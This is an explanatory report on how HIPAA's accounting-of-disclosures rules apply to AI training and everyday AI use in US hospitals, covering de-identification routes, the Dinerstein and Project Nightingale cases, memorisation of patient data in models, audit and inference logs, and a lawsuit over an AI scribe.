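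In 2011 HHS avoided the term "electronic health record" because nobody could agree on what it included. If HHS now returns to section 13405(c), the definition will make it harder for a hospital to argue that a disclosure from its billing or imaging system wasn't "through an electronic health record". The definition doesn't solve the other problem from 2010, that systems couldn't distinguish disclosures from uses.

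The rule also adds to the sharing that patients won't see. Gayed notes that its new permission to disclose PHI to social services agencies and community organisations will sit in section 164.506, which covers treatment, payment and operations. The accounting leaves out disclosures made for those purposes, so what an insurer tells a housing agency about a member probably won't appear in that member's accounting.

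HHS's priorities have changed since 2009. Congress wanted patients to know more about where their electronic records went, but since 2018 the department has mainly worked to remove obstacles to sharing. Hughes (2026) reports in *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps* that OCR's director, Paula Stannard, is "convinced" the new rule will improve data sharing and care coordination.

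Cost is also a factor. HHS presents the rule as deregulatory, with savings that exceed costs every year. Gayed gives HHS's first-year estimates as $798.13 million in savings and $783.98 million in costs, a margin of only about $14 million. A new accounting duty for every hospital and insurer in the country could easily have cost more than that.

No accounting rule appears to be on the way. WEDI, an industry group for electronic health data, lists two Privacy Rule entries for 2026 on the government's regular agenda of rules in preparation. One is the rule that HHS has now published. The other is a proposal on how quickly organisations must answer access requests, which HHS expected to issue in November 2026. Inside Privacy's *OMB Publishes 2026 Unified Agenda Signaling Upcoming Health Privacy and Interoperability Updates* describes the second proposal the same way. HHS can propose a rule that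 isn't on the agenda, but the deadlines Congress set in 2009 passed long ago, and Congress set no penalty for missing them.

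## Would a patient learn that their record was used to train a model?

A patient usually would not learn that their record was used to train a model. Records can lawfully reach a training set by several routes, but normally an accounting of disclosures includes an entry only when outside researchers receive identifiable records for a study without the patients' permission. Even then, the patient may learn only that the study might have included them.

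If a hospital builds a sepsis model from the records of 200,000 past admissions, a former patient may not be able to find out whether her record was used. That depends on decisions she had no part in: who trained the model, what the hospital removed from the records first, and how it classified the purpose of the training.

### Training on identifiable records

In the simplest arrangement, the hospital's staff train the model on the hospital's own computers. If the goal is to improve the hospital's care, the hospital can treat the training as health care operations, which require neither patients' permission nor ethics review. It must use only the minimum data the task needs, though that may be a great deal. Because the records never leave the hospital, the training is a use rather than a disclosure, so it doesn't appear in the accounting of disclosures.

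If the hospital hires a vendor to train the model under a business associate contract, sending the records is a disclosure. The hospital doesn't have to include it in the accounting either, because the purpose is still its own operations. The University of California, San Francisco gives its staff a similar example, in which it doesn't need to account for PHI it sends to an outside party for its own quality improvement.

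The hospital can also give identifiable records to a university or company for research, if an ethics or privacy board waives the need for patients' permission. The board must find that the study poses minimal risk to privacy, which requires a plan to protect the identifiers, a plan to destroy them as early as possible, and written assurances against reuse. It must also find that the researchers couldn't practicably do the study without the waiver or without the identifiable records. Collecting 200,000 signatures is rarely practicable, so large training projects can often show that they need the waiver.

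The hospital must include disclosures made under a waiver in the accounting, but for a project of this size it can instead give the patient a shorter list of studies that may have included them. If the hospital's researchers train the model in-house under the same waiver, the accounting has no entry because nothing was disclosed.

Patients can also agree to the training. A valid authorisation must describe the information, identify who will disclose and receive it, state the purpose, and give an end date or event, although a research form may say that the permission never expires. The accounting omits these disclosures on the assumption that the patient already knows about them. That assumption is less reasonable for someone who signed a broad research form eight years ago than for someone who joined a study last month.

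If a hospital receives something of value from the recipient in exchange for PHI, HIPAA generally treats the disclosure as a sale, and the patient must sign an authorisation that mentions the payment. HHS counts benefits in kind as well as money. A hospital that supplies records for research may still charge what it costs to prepare and send them. The accounting leaves out authorised sales because the patient has already signed an authorisation. It should include any other sale, but a hospital that didn't recognise the deal as a sale probably won't have recorded it.

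### De-identified data and limited data sets

Many developers don't need to know who the patients are, and HIPAA gives hospitals two ways to de-identify records. Under the safe harbor method, the hospital removes eighteen kinds of identifier relating to the patient and to her relatives, employers and household members. These include names, telephone numbers, email addresses, record numbers, full-face photographs and any other unique identifying code. The hospital can keep only the year of any date connected with the patient, and it must group ages of 90 and over into a single category. It can keep only the first three digits of a ZIP code, and only if more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover. It must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from what remains.

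The other method is expert determination. Someone with suitable statistical knowledge must conclude that "the risk is very small" that the expected recipient could identify a patient, and must document the analysis. HIPAA sets no numerical limit for this risk. The expert can keep details that safe harbor would remove, such as exact dates, if other measures keep the risk low. The expert must also consider other information reasonably available to the recipient, so a data set that is acceptable to give a small laboratory could be too risky to give a company that holds location histories on millions of people.

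A limited data set is a middle category in which the hospital removes sixteen kinds of direct identifier but can keep full dates, ages, towns and five-digit postcodes. These details are useful for training. For example, a model that predicts deterioration needs the order and timing of events. The recipient may use the data only for research, public health or health care operations, and must sign a data use agreement that forbids it to identify or contact the patients.

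Neither kind of data appears in an accounting.

Written notes make both categories less reliable, because names and places can turn up anywhere in the text. Hospitals use software to find them, and its accuracy varies widely. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a test in which a neural network trained on one collection of notes found only 39 percent of the names in another, while dictionary-based tools found 97 percent. According to *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), a language model with instructions tailored to one institution can also find identifiers that human checkers left out of the answer keys used to grade such software.

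If the software leaves names in, the data does not meet safe harbor and the disclosure may belong in the accounting. The hospital is unlikely to list it because it believes it sent de-identified data.

| Route to training | Main conditions | In the accounting? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital trains its own model as operations | Minimum necessary data; general knowledge is not the primary purpose | No | It is a use |
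| Vendor trains a model for the hospital | Business associate contract | No | Disclosure for operations |
| De-identified data | Safe harbor or expert determination | No | It is not PHI |
| Limited data set | Sixteen identifiers removed; data use agreement | No | Specific exception |
| Research under a waiver, outside researchers | Board approval; minimal privacy risk | Yes, but perhaps only as a study that may have included the patient | No exception applies |
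| Research under a waiver, hospital's own researchers | Same | No | It is a use |
| Patient authorisation | Signed form with the required details | No | Specific exception |
| Sale of PHI | Authorisation that mentions the payment | No if authorised; yes if not | An unauthorised sale fits no exception |

### Operations or research?

The same team could train the same model on the same records as either operations or research. HIPAA defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to "generalizable knowledge", and a quality study counts as operations only if such knowledge isn't its primary purpose. The classification therefore depends on the hospital's intent, which the hospital initially judges for itself.

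Some projects are easy to classify as operations or research. A model that helps one hospital decide where to send its emergency nurses is operations. A university study of whether certain blood pressure patterns predict sepsis, intended from the start for a journal, is research. Publication alone doesn't determine the category. In its commentary on the original Privacy Rule, HHS accepted that a hospital might later want to share the results of an internal evaluation more widely, and advised the hospital to document the change of purpose when that happens.

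Commercial products are harder to classify as research or not. Suppose the hospital and a software company build the sepsis model together so that the company can sell it elsewhere. Having to work on new patients can't be enough to make the project research, because any useful model has to do that, even one used only on the ward where its developers built it. This weakens the argument that the project is research because the product depends on patterns that hold for patients in other hospitals.

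The project arguably counts as operations, because the definition includes business planning and development. But that business has to be the hospital's, not a software company's product line. The project may also be neither research nor operations, in which case the hospital would need every patient's authorisation or would have to de-identify the records first. That seems the most natural reading for a product meant mainly for other customers.

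The classification affects patients because uses classed as operations get no outside review and never appear in the accounting of disclosures. A hospital that is honestly unsure which category applies has good reason to choose operations. *Artificial Intelligence and the HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Tovino, 2025), a survey of how HIPAA applies to AI, lists quality assurance and outcomes evaluation among the AI activities that might not require a patient's authorisation. It also lists the disclosure of "allegedly de-identified information" to technology companies for their AI projects.

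### What vendors may do with their clients' records

A company that transcribes visits or scores charts for hundreds of hospitals holds excellent training data that could improve its own product. Under HIPAA, such a business associate may use PHI only as its contract or the law allows, and the contract generally can't permit anything that would violate the Privacy Rule if the hospital did it.

That limit has two exceptions, and vendors have tried to fit product improvement into both. A contract may let the vendor use PHI for its own "proper management and administration". It may also let the vendor perform data aggregation, HIPAA's term for combining several clients' PHI for analyses that relate to those clients' operations. A vendor could argue that improving its software is part of managing its business, or that a model trained on fifty hospitals' data serves all fifty.

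The data aggregation argument is the better of the two, at least where the clients who supplied the records also use the model. It weakens once the vendor sells the model to new customers. If taken far enough, the management argument would let a vendor do almost anything profitable with patients' records, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that ties the vendor to its client's purposes. HHS hasn't issued a clear answer on AI training, so much depends on each contract's wording and how much risk the vendor will accept.

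HHS guidance treats de-identifying protected health information as a use of it, so a vendor needs its client's permission in the contract. Once the vendor has properly de-identified the data with that permission, HIPAA no longer limits what the vendor does with the data. A single sentence in a contract can therefore let a vendor train a model on a hospital's de-identified records, and neither the hospital nor the vendor has to tell the patients.

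Even training that breaks the contract might not appear in an accounting. Suppose a vendor receives charts to draft visit notes and then, without permission, trains its next product on them. The hospital can leave out the original disclosure because it was lawful and for operations. The training took place inside the vendor, so it looks like an unlawful use rather than a disclosure, and an accounting covers only disclosures. The patient might still learn of the training through a breach notice. HIPAA presumes that an improper use is a breach requiring notice to patients, unless the organisation shows a low probability that the information was compromised.

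### *Dinerstein v. Google*

The best-known court case about training on hospital records, *Dinerstein v. Google* (2020), began with a partnership between Google and the University of Chicago. In May 2017 Google announced that the two would use machine learning to predict medical events, such as readmissions. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, the university had agreed to send Google the electronic records of every adult who used its hospital's services between January 2010 and June 2016.

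The records included diagnoses, procedures, medications, laboratory values and vital signs. UCSF supplied records for the same research, but only Chicago's came with dates of service and free-text notes. The partners publicly described the data as "de-identified" but called it "the Limited Data Set" in their contract. The contract's term was more accurate, provided the notes were free of the direct identifiers that a limited data set must exclude. Dates of service are enough to disqualify data from HIPAA's safe harbor method of de-identification, which allows only the year.

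Matt Dinerstein stayed in the hospital twice in June 2015. The admission form he received said he agreed that the hospital could share his medical information for research approved by its ethics board, that the research might have commercial value, and that he would not be paid. In its privacy notice, the hospital said researchers might use records without his authorisation if the board allowed it, and promised to ask his written permission before any sale. The passages the court quoted from these documents didn't mention Google or machine learning.

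An accounting of disclosures would probably not have helped Dinerstein. If the records were a valid limited data set, the university could leave the transfer out. If names remained in the notes, as he suspected, that exception wouldn't apply, and the transfer would probably have belonged on the list, either as research under a waiver or as an unlawful disclosure. But the university maintained that it had removed the identifiers, so it would have had no reason to list the transfer. Dinerstein could work out that his record was included, but only because the partnership was public and the contract covered every adult patient in the period.

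He sued in 2019 on behalf of all those patients. He argued that Google could match the dates in the records with location data from patients' phones to work out who they were. He cited research in which researchers had re-identified 43 percent of patients in one set of records and 95 percent of adults in another, but he didn't allege that Google had identified anyone.

His other main argument was that the university had sold the records. In exchange, it received a perpetual licence to use the trained models for its own non-commercial research. If such a licence counts as payment, many hospital partnerships could be sales that require every patient's authorisation, since hospitals would naturally ask for a share in the resulting model.

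Dinerstein couldn't sue under HIPAA itself, so he relied on state law, including contract and privacy claims. In September 2020 the district court held that he had standing for those claims, meaning his alleged injury was real enough for a federal court to hear the case. The court also found no legal authority for the claim that HIPAA gives patients a property interest in their health data (*Dinerstein v. Google and University of Chicago*, 2020). It then dismissed the whole case. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2020), the court ruled that he hadn't adequately alleged any economic damage.

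The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit ended the case on 11 July 2023 on narrower grounds, holding that Dinerstein had no standing, according to Midpage's case summary, *Matt Dinerstein v. Google LLC* (2023). The court found that neither the transfer of anonymised records nor a broken promise that had caused him no loss was a concrete injury. The risk that Google might one day identify him was too speculative, particularly since its contract forbade it to try. Morgan Lewis' *Privacy Class Action Against Google, University of Chicago Medical Center Rejected* (2023) called the decision "a major win for privacy compliance officers".

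The appeals court dismissed the case for lack of standing, so it didn't decide whether the transfer had complied with HIPAA or whether the licence was payment. OCR doesn't appear to have announced any action over the transfer. Under the standing rule, future patients need evidence that someone has re-identified or misused their records, but this would normally happen inside a company whose systems they can't see.

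### Ascension and Google

The other well-known case involved far more identifiable data and a simpler legal justification. In November 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Ascension, a Catholic hospital chain operating in 21 states, was moving its patients' records to Google under an arrangement called Project Nightingale. The records included names, birth dates, diagnoses, laboratory results and hospital histories, and the project could eventually cover up to 50 million people. At least 150 Google employees reportedly had access to some of the records. Ascension had not told its patients or their doctors.

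As Ascension's business associate, Google was moving the chain's records to its cloud service and building tools for clinicians, including one to search a patient's whole history. The newspaper reported that Google was also using the data to design AI software that would suggest changes to patients' care. Both organisations said the arrangement complied with HIPAA, and Google promised not to combine the records with its consumer data.

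If Google used the records only to build tools for Ascension, sharing them without anyone's permission was probably lawful as a disclosure for treatment and operations. Patients would have found nothing about it in an accounting of disclosures. If HHS had put the 2009 HITECH Act's accounting requirement into effect, patients might at least have found Google's name in the accounting or on a list of Ascension's contractors.

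The main legal question is how far Google's work served its own products. A search tool built for Ascension could later be sold to other hospitals, and outsiders couldn't tell from the public statements which work was for Ascension and which was for Google's own products. Patients learned about the project from a newspaper report. OCR opened an inquiry within days, but seven years later it appears not to have announced a finding on whether the project was lawful.

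### Can a trained model contain PHI?

In all these cases, the finished model might retain the patient's information. A model doesn't store patients' charts as a database does, and most patients' records affect its parameters too slightly to detect. But a model can memorise particular pieces of its training data, meaning that it can reproduce them. If someone can extract identifiable facts about a patient from the model, there is a strong argument that it contains PHI, since the definition of PHI covers information in any form.

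In January 2025, HHS proposed changes to the Security Rule and took the position that electronic PHI in AI training data and prediction models is protected, according to CCSB's *HIPAA Update* (2026). That position implies that a prediction model can contain PHI, but it includes no test for deciding which models do. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) reports that HHS has postponed the final rule until July 2027.

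Recent experiments suggest that how much a model retains from its training records depends heavily on the kind of model. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) report the most worrying results in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*. They fine-tuned an openly available 8-billion-parameter language model on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale's health system to help it diagnose disease. They left the identifiers in to measure how much the model would retain.

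In 10,000 responses, the model reproduced 3,192 pieces of PHI, which the researchers checked against the original records. Of these, 2,212 were dates or ages, 901 were names and 79 were locations. Not all the names were patients', since the paper's example is a doctor's signature on a scan. The researchers also read 200 responses that overlapped noticeably with the records and found another 30 identifiers that their detection software had missed, and 98 other sensitive details, such as histories of substance use.

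The model copied more when the researchers included more of the record in the prompt. About 2 percent of its responses to 50-token prompts repeated a run of 30 tokens (words or parts of words) from the training data, compared with 28 percent for 500-token prompts. Some of this was standard hospital phrasing, since the same model scored 7 percent on the longer prompts before fine-tuning. Stopping the training early didn't fully prevent memorisation, which rose well before the model reached its best diagnostic accuracy.

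Models trained on medical codes instead of written notes seem to reveal much less. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested a model that predicts the next events in a patient's history, trained on MIMIC-IV, a public collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. The team gave the model parts of real patients' histories, with any direct mention of a sensitive condition removed, and counted how often it predicted that condition.

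Given only basic demographic details, the model never predicted a sensitive condition often enough for the team to flag it. Given the first 50 codes in a patient's record, it did so for mental health conditions in 202 cases, and was right in 72 percent of them. A correct prediction doesn't necessarily mean the model memorized the patient's record. In the researchers' example, a good model should identify tuberculosis as a possibility for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, whether or not that patient was in its training data. But if it predicts tuberculosis from knee pain and high blood pressure only because the training data showed that this patient had the disease, it has leaked information from her record.

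The team also tried to tell from the model's behaviour whether a particular patient was in its training data. They compared 10,000 samples from patients inside and outside the training set and found no statistically significant difference. A few individual cases still needed a closer look. In one, the model was given little more than a 48-year-old's history of falls and predicted alcohol abuse in 31 percent of its attempts.

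In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) designed a cleaner test of memorisation. They trained a model on the MIMIC-IV histories of 228,508 patients and attached a random label, A or B, to the end of each. Because the labels had no medical meaning, the model could recover them only by memorising individual patients. The model memorised very little, scoring 0.549 for patients in its training data and 0.500 for others, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

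The same team compared 300 patients with depression from the training data and 300 from outside it. They gave a matching model, trained without the labels, just enough of each history to single the patient out. It predicted depression in 16.4 percent of attempts for the first group and 16.8 percent for the second, so being in the training data made no measurable difference. But when the researchers deliberately overtrained a model on only 1,000 patients, it recovered their random labels perfectly.

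These results give no reason to treat every model trained on patient records as PHI. A language model fine-tuned on a few thousand unedited notes probably is PHI, but a small model trained on the de-identified codes of a very large group probably isn't. Most of the attacks also required part of the patient's real record, which an insurer or a former employer in a lawsuit might have but a curious neighbour wouldn't. The reassuring results come from small models and may not hold for the much larger systems that companies now build, because Li and colleagues found that larger models memorise more.

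### What happens if the hospital shares the model?

If a model contains PHI, giving a copy to another organisation is a disclosure of PHI. Letting outsiders query the model is arguably also a disclosure, because HIPAA's definition includes providing access. Whether the disclosure appears in the accounting depends, as usual, on its purpose. Sending the model to a contractor that runs it for the hospital would be a disclosure for operations, so the accounting would leave it out. The accounting would include a disclosure to a university for research under a waiver. Selling the model to a software company would be a sale of PHI, which would require authorisation from every patient whose information the model contains.

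Hospitals would find these rules very hard to apply. An accounting entry has to describe what the hospital disclosed about the patient, and the hospital usually can't tell which of 200,000 patients' records a model has memorized, or which details. It could list a disclosure for every patient, which would be wrong for most of them, or list no disclosures at all. The "may or may not have been disclosed" wording would fit well, but HIPAA allows it only for research.

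A more workable approach would be to test the model before sharing it and have an expert determine whether the risk of identifying anyone is very small. If it is, the hospital could treat the model as de-identified and leave it out of the accounting. Stibbe and colleagues' results suggest that some models could pass, while Li and colleagues' results suggest that others would fail. HIPAA doesn't explicitly provide for certifying a model this way, but the expert method doesn't obviously prevent it.

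### Can a patient withdraw her record?

HIPAA gives patients no right to have their records deleted. They can ask a hospital to restrict how it uses their information for operations, but the hospital can usually refuse. Patients who signed an authorisation can revoke it in writing at any time. Revocation stops new uses and disclosures, but doesn't undo what the hospital has already done relying on the authorisation. Under HHS guidance, researchers can also keep using data they already hold where they need it to protect the integrity of a study. A patient who revokes after training has finished would probably have no right to make anyone change the model.

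The contract between a hospital and its vendor may offer more protection. When the contract ends, the vendor must return or destroy all PHI it holds, if feasible, and otherwise keep protecting it. If a model contains PHI, this requirement arguably applies to the model too. However, the hospital would have to enforce the contract, and patients normally never see it.

The only certain way to remove a record from a model is to retrain the model without it. Stibbe and colleagues allowed four days to train their model, so a hospital could retrain a similar one occasionally, but not for every request. Retraining a large commercial model for one patient would be prohibitively expensive. Researchers are developing cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, but it is difficult to prove that these remove every trace of a record.

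Further training doesn't reliably erase old material either. Li and colleagues found that up to 87 percent of what one medical model had memorised from clinical guidelines was still there after fine-tuning on new tasks. Hospital notes pose another problem because clinicians often copy text from one day's note to the next. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) reports that a near-duplicate can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. Deleting one version of a note might therefore achieve little if similar versions remain in the training data.

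Regulators can order a company to destroy an entire model. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, required this in settlements with the photo app Everalbum in 2021 and with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, in 2022, over data it alleged they had obtained improperly. These weren't HIPAA cases, and the remedy depends on a regulator proving or settling a claim of wrongdoing. A patient whose hospital lawfully trained a model on her record has no comparable remedy, so a choice about whether to include it would help her most before training begins.

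## Does everyday AI use leave a trace the patient can obtain?

Everyday AI use almost always leaves a trace, but patients usually have no right to see it. A hospital's EHR logs who or what opened a chart, and an AI vendor may keep the text sent to its model and the model's answer. The accounting of disclosures omits all of this because nearly every step of an ordinary AI request is either an internal use or a disclosure for treatment or operations. Patients who want the logs generally have to sue for them.

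### One request, from chart to answer

Suppose a hospital doctor is about to see a man who came in overnight with heart failure. She opens his chart and clicks a button for a summary. The EHR selects his recent notes, medication list and test results and sends them to a vendor the hospital has hired. The vendor rents its computing power, so it passes the text to a cloud company, which runs the model. The summary comes back by the same route perhaps ten seconds after her click.

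| Step | Use or disclosure? | Why the accounting normally omits it | Likely trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor opens the chart | Use by the hospital | It covers only disclosures | Hospital's audit log |
| EHR sends extracts to the vendor | Disclosure to a business associate | Treatment or operations | Hospital's and vendor's audit logs |
| Vendor passes them to the cloud company | Disclosure by a business associate | Treatment or operations | Vendor's and cloud company's audit logs |
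| Cloud company runs the model | Use by the cloud company | It covers only disclosures | Inference log, if anyone keeps one |
| Summary returns to the hospital | Disclosure by the cloud company, then by the vendor | Treatment or operations | Same logs as on the way out |
| EHR displays and saves the summary | Use by the hospital | It covers only disclosures | Hospital's audit log and perhaps the chart |

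Of all the participants, the patient is least likely to have heard of the cloud company, and the hospital may have no contract with it, but HIPAA still applies. HHS's *HIPAA Administrative Simplification* (2013), a combined text of the rules, defines business associates to include subcontractors that handle PHI for another business associate. The hospital's contract binds the vendor, and the vendor needs a similar contract with the cloud company.

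The accounting doesn't name the cloud company, although in principle it could, since it has to include disclosures by business associates. The company is left out because the text is still being sent to fulfill the doctor's request. A chart summary could arguably count as either treatment or operations, but the accounting excludes disclosures for both purposes.

The HITECH Act's unfinished reform would have changed two or three rows of this table. The patient could have learned the vendor's name, and perhaps the cloud company's by asking the vendor. He still wouldn't have seen a record of the doctor opening the chart or the model processing it.

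The man's request should have a different result if the hospital has no contract with the AI company. If the doctor pastes his notes into a consumer chatbot, that disclosure breaks the Privacy Rule, and the hospital should list it in the accounting if it finds out. The accounting therefore includes the doctor's violation, at least in theory, but omits the hospital's approved AI system, which may process every patient's chart.

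### What an audit log records

The Security Rule provision at 45 CFR 164.312(b) requires organisations to record and examine activity in electronic systems, but it doesn't specify what logs must contain or how often organisations must review them. According to HHS's 2025 proposal to revise the rule, *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (Federal Register), each organisation decides what is reasonable based on its risk analysis and technical capabilities. HHS also wrote that OCR's investigations had found organisations that may not have had adequate audit controls or reviewed their logs in time.

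The technical criteria HHS uses to certify EHR software are more specific, and doctors and hospitals in some Medicare programmes have had to use certified products. Under the 2015 criteria, the software must be able to record the date and time of each action, the patient, the user, the type of action (such as viewing, changing or printing) and the data involved. Logging must be on by default, and the software must not let users alter or delete past entries. The criteria didn't require the log to include a reason for the access.

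An entry for the heart failure patient might show that user 48213 viewed his progress notes at 9:12 a.m. on a Tuesday. The hospital can match the number to the doctor's name. If the EHR logs the transmission to the vendor separately, a second entry might show that an interface account read his notes, medication list and results three seconds later. Some systems may record only the first entry.

The hospital's log covers only the hospital's own systems. The Security Rule also requires business associates, here the vendor and the cloud company, to log activity in theirs. Those systems may not meet the EHR certification criteria, because certification applies to individual products and an AI tool that plugs into a certified EHR may not be certified itself. To reconstruct a ten-second request, somebody might have to match entries from three companies that use different account names and patient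 numbers, or no patient numbers.

HIPAA sets no clear period for keeping audit logs. Organisations must keep their Security Rule policies for six years, along with documentation of any activity that the rule requires them to document. Section 164.312(b) uses the word "record" instead of "document", so lawyers can argue about whether the six-year rule covers raw logs. Many hospitals keep them for six years to be safe. HHS's 2025 proposal suggests that they don't have to, since it would let each organisation's own policies determine how long it keeps records of activity.

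### What an inference log records

An audit log would show that the vendor's software received data about the heart failure patient at 9.12, and an inference log would show what the software did with it. A full inference log entry contains the instructions to the model, the extracts from the chart, the model's name and version, and the summary it produced. If the summary left out an allergy, the entry would show whether the allergy was missing from the extracts or the model had omitted it.

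No HIPAA provision requires anyone to keep an inference log. If one exists, the vendor usually controls it, though some hospitals route requests through their own systems and keep a copy. Vendors have good reasons to keep logs, such as tracing errors, detecting misuse and, if the contract permits, improving the product. They also have good reason not to, because a log is a second copy of parts of thousands of charts, stored outside the hospital and as useful to a thief as the originals.

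Retention terms vary a lot, and patients rarely see them. In 2025, OpenAI normally kept developers' inputs and its models' outputs for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Approved customers could get "zero data retention", under which it kept neither. A court can also override a deletion schedule. In May 2025, the judge in the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered it to preserve output that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero-retention terms.

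Zero retention removes the risk that the vendor's copy of a patient's chart will leak or end up in a training set, but it also removes the best evidence of what the model received and produced. If the doctor read the summary and closed it without saving, there may be no copy anywhere, and the audit logs will record only that a request took place. Running the request again won't reliably reproduce the summary, because the chart will have changed, the vendor may have replaced the model, and language models can give different answers to identical input.

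A hospital can avoid much of this trade-off by keeping the inference log on its own systems and having the vendor delete everything. It then has to pay for the storage and protect another large collection of PHI. A patient's lawyer could also later use the log as evidence against the hospital, which may deter some hospitals.

### One patient, five days

HHS designed the accounting for occasional disclosures, but AI systems can run far more often. A risk model that scores a patient every 15 minutes runs 96 times a day, or 480 times over a five-day stay.

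Other software adds to this. Suppose a note-drafting tool helps with three notes a day and makes two log entries for each, one when it reads the chart and one when it saves the draft. Suppose the doctors also use an AI agent to search the chart twice a day, and it opens 40 documents each time. These numbers are illustrative, but they aren't unreasonably high for a patient with a long history.

| Software | Activity | Log entries in five days |
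|---|---|---|
| Risk model | One run every 15 minutes | 480 |
| Note-drafting tool | Three notes a day, two entries each | 30 |
| AI agent | Two searches a day, 40 documents each | 400 |
| **Total** | | **910** |

If 40 staff members each opened the chart six times, they would add 240 entries, so software would account for about four-fifths of the log. The software's entries would fill 23 printed pages at 40 lines a page. The total also depends on how the system counts actions. If it logs each run of the risk model as three actions, one each for reading vital signs, test results and medications, the model's 480 entries become 1,440.

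None of this would appear in an accounting today. Even the HITECH Act's broader accounting would have covered the 480 runs only if a vendor ran the model and received the data through the EHR.

A list of 480 nearly identical lines would be useless to most patients, but organisations could summarise it rather than tell them nothing. The existing accounting rule already lets organisations summarise some repeated disclosures to a single recipient. A similar entry could report that a vendor's sepsis model scored the patient every 15 minutes from 3 May to 8 May. It is harder to show which scores affected care. Perhaps two of the 480 crossed the alert threshold and brought a nurse to the bedside. An ordinary audit log records those two runs the same way as the other 478, so somebody would have to combine the log with the model's output to find them.

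### Entries with no person behind them

The log may also not name a person, because software that runs by itself usually signs in through a service account, which belongs to a program instead of an employee. For example, an entry might show that "svc_analytics" read a patient's vital signs at 3:15 a.m. No one requested that run, so there is no name to record, and the log probably doesn't give a purpose either. If several programs share the account, even the hospital may have trouble telling which one read the chart.

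The current Security Rule gives hospitals limited help with tracking AI use. It requires a unique name or number for each user, but it defines a user as a "person or entity" with authorised access, which doesn't obviously include a program. According to an article from AHIMA, the association for health information managers, identifying the user may be difficult when the user is AI, and AI should meet the same standard for audit controls as people do.

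AI agents make the problem worse because they choose what to read at each step based on what they have just found, whereas a risk model uses the same measurements every time. If a doctor asks whether a patient has ever reacted badly to the dye used in scans, the agent might search for the dye's name, open some radiology reports, follow a reference to an old admission and read a psychiatric note from that week. The doctor sees a two-line answer, and the log may be the only record of what the agent read.

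That log's usefulness depends on the account the agent uses. If the agent works under the doctor's login, the log will show her opening 40 documents that she never saw, which could look like snooping or, in a malpractice case, like proof that she had read a warning. If the agent has a service account, the log will show the documents but may omit the doctor who asked the question. A good entry would identify the agent, the doctor and the task. This is technically feasible because FHIR, the standard that many EHRs use to exchange data, has an audit record format with room for multiple participants and a purpose. Hospitals and vendors would have to fill in those fields consistently, but the Security Rule doesn't specifically require them to.

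### Can a patient demand the logs?

HIPAA probably doesn't require a hospital to give a patient its audit log. The right of access covers only the designated record set. Audit logs probably fall outside it, because hospitals keep them to secure their systems and don't normally consult them to decide on anyone's treatment or coverage. In 2011, HHS also proposed the access report as a new right, which would have made little sense if patients could already demand the logs.

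Inference logs are harder to classify, because they contain extracts from the patient's chart and text about his health. A vendor's log that only engineers consult to fix faults is probably outside the designated record set. The patient has a better argument for access if clinicians use the log to make decisions about his care. Whether the outputs are accessible records is a separate question.

The first rulings on AI recordings suggest that courts may be reluctant to give patients rights to them. In 2026 a Washington judge decided that patients have no right to the audio that AI scribes record, according to the American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. The judge treated the audio as administrative and compared it to a doctor's handwritten notes. The comparison is reasonable in that both are raw material for the final note, but a recording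 has the patient's own words, not just what the doctor chose to write down, and could show that the final note is wrong. Courts elsewhere don't have to follow the ruling.

Patients who sue have had more success with audit logs. Before trial, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other through discovery, and malpractice lawyers now often ask for a chart's "audit trail." It can show when a doctor looked at a test result, or that someone rewrote a note after the patient got worse. In *Gilbert v. Highland Hospital* (2016), a New York trial court ordered a hospital to produce one without first requiring proof that anyone had altered the chart.

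In *Vargas v. Lee* (2019), another New York malpractice case, the trial judge refused a similar request, but an appeals court reversed the decision. The patient's side wanted the audit trail only for a particular period in hospital. The appeals court found that the audit trail was reasonably likely to yield relevant evidence, and that the hospital hadn't shown that producing it would be improper or unduly burdensome. The limited period probably helped, since a request for every entry in every system over ten years would be much easier to resist.

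Discovery is a poor substitute for a patient's right, though. It requires a legal claim with enough money at stake to pay a lawyer, and often an expert to interpret the log. A person who only wants to know whether a model processed her chart has no such claim. Malpractice patients also often sue a year or more after the event, too late to obtain inference logs from a vendor that deletes them after 30 days. Before filing suit, a lawyer can demand that the hospital and vendor preserve evidence, but the patient has to learn about the AI tool and hire the lawyer before the logs are deleted.

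### The Sharp HealthCare lawsuit

Jose Saucedo, a patient in San Diego, found out about one such tool by reading his own medical notes. He had an appointment in July 2025 at a clinic run by Sharp HealthCare, which had started using an AI scribe called Abridge in April. According to his notes, he had been told about the recording and had consented to it, but Saucedo says neither was true (de Marco, 2025, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*).

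He filed a proposed class action in the San Diego Superior Court in late November 2025. The complaint, as quoted by the news site ArcaMax, accuses Sharp of "surreptitiously recording entire medical consultations". It alleges that the app captured everything people said in the examination room and sent the audio to Abridge's servers, where the company's employees could review it. It also alleges that Abridge automatically added the false statements about consent to patients' charts.

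When Saucedo contacted Sharp, the clinic apologised and confirmed the recording, according to the complaint. It told him the file could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month before deletion. A patient who read her notes six weeks after a visit might not learn of the recording until after it was deleted.

The suit relies on California law. The state requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it, and its medical privacy statute requires written authorisation for some disclosures to outside companies. Saucedo wants damages, corrections to patients' records, and an order barring Sharp from using the tool without proper consent. In the complaint, Saucedo estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients and cites a state law that allows damages of $5,000 per violation. At one violation per patient, damages for 100,000 patients would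 total $500 million.

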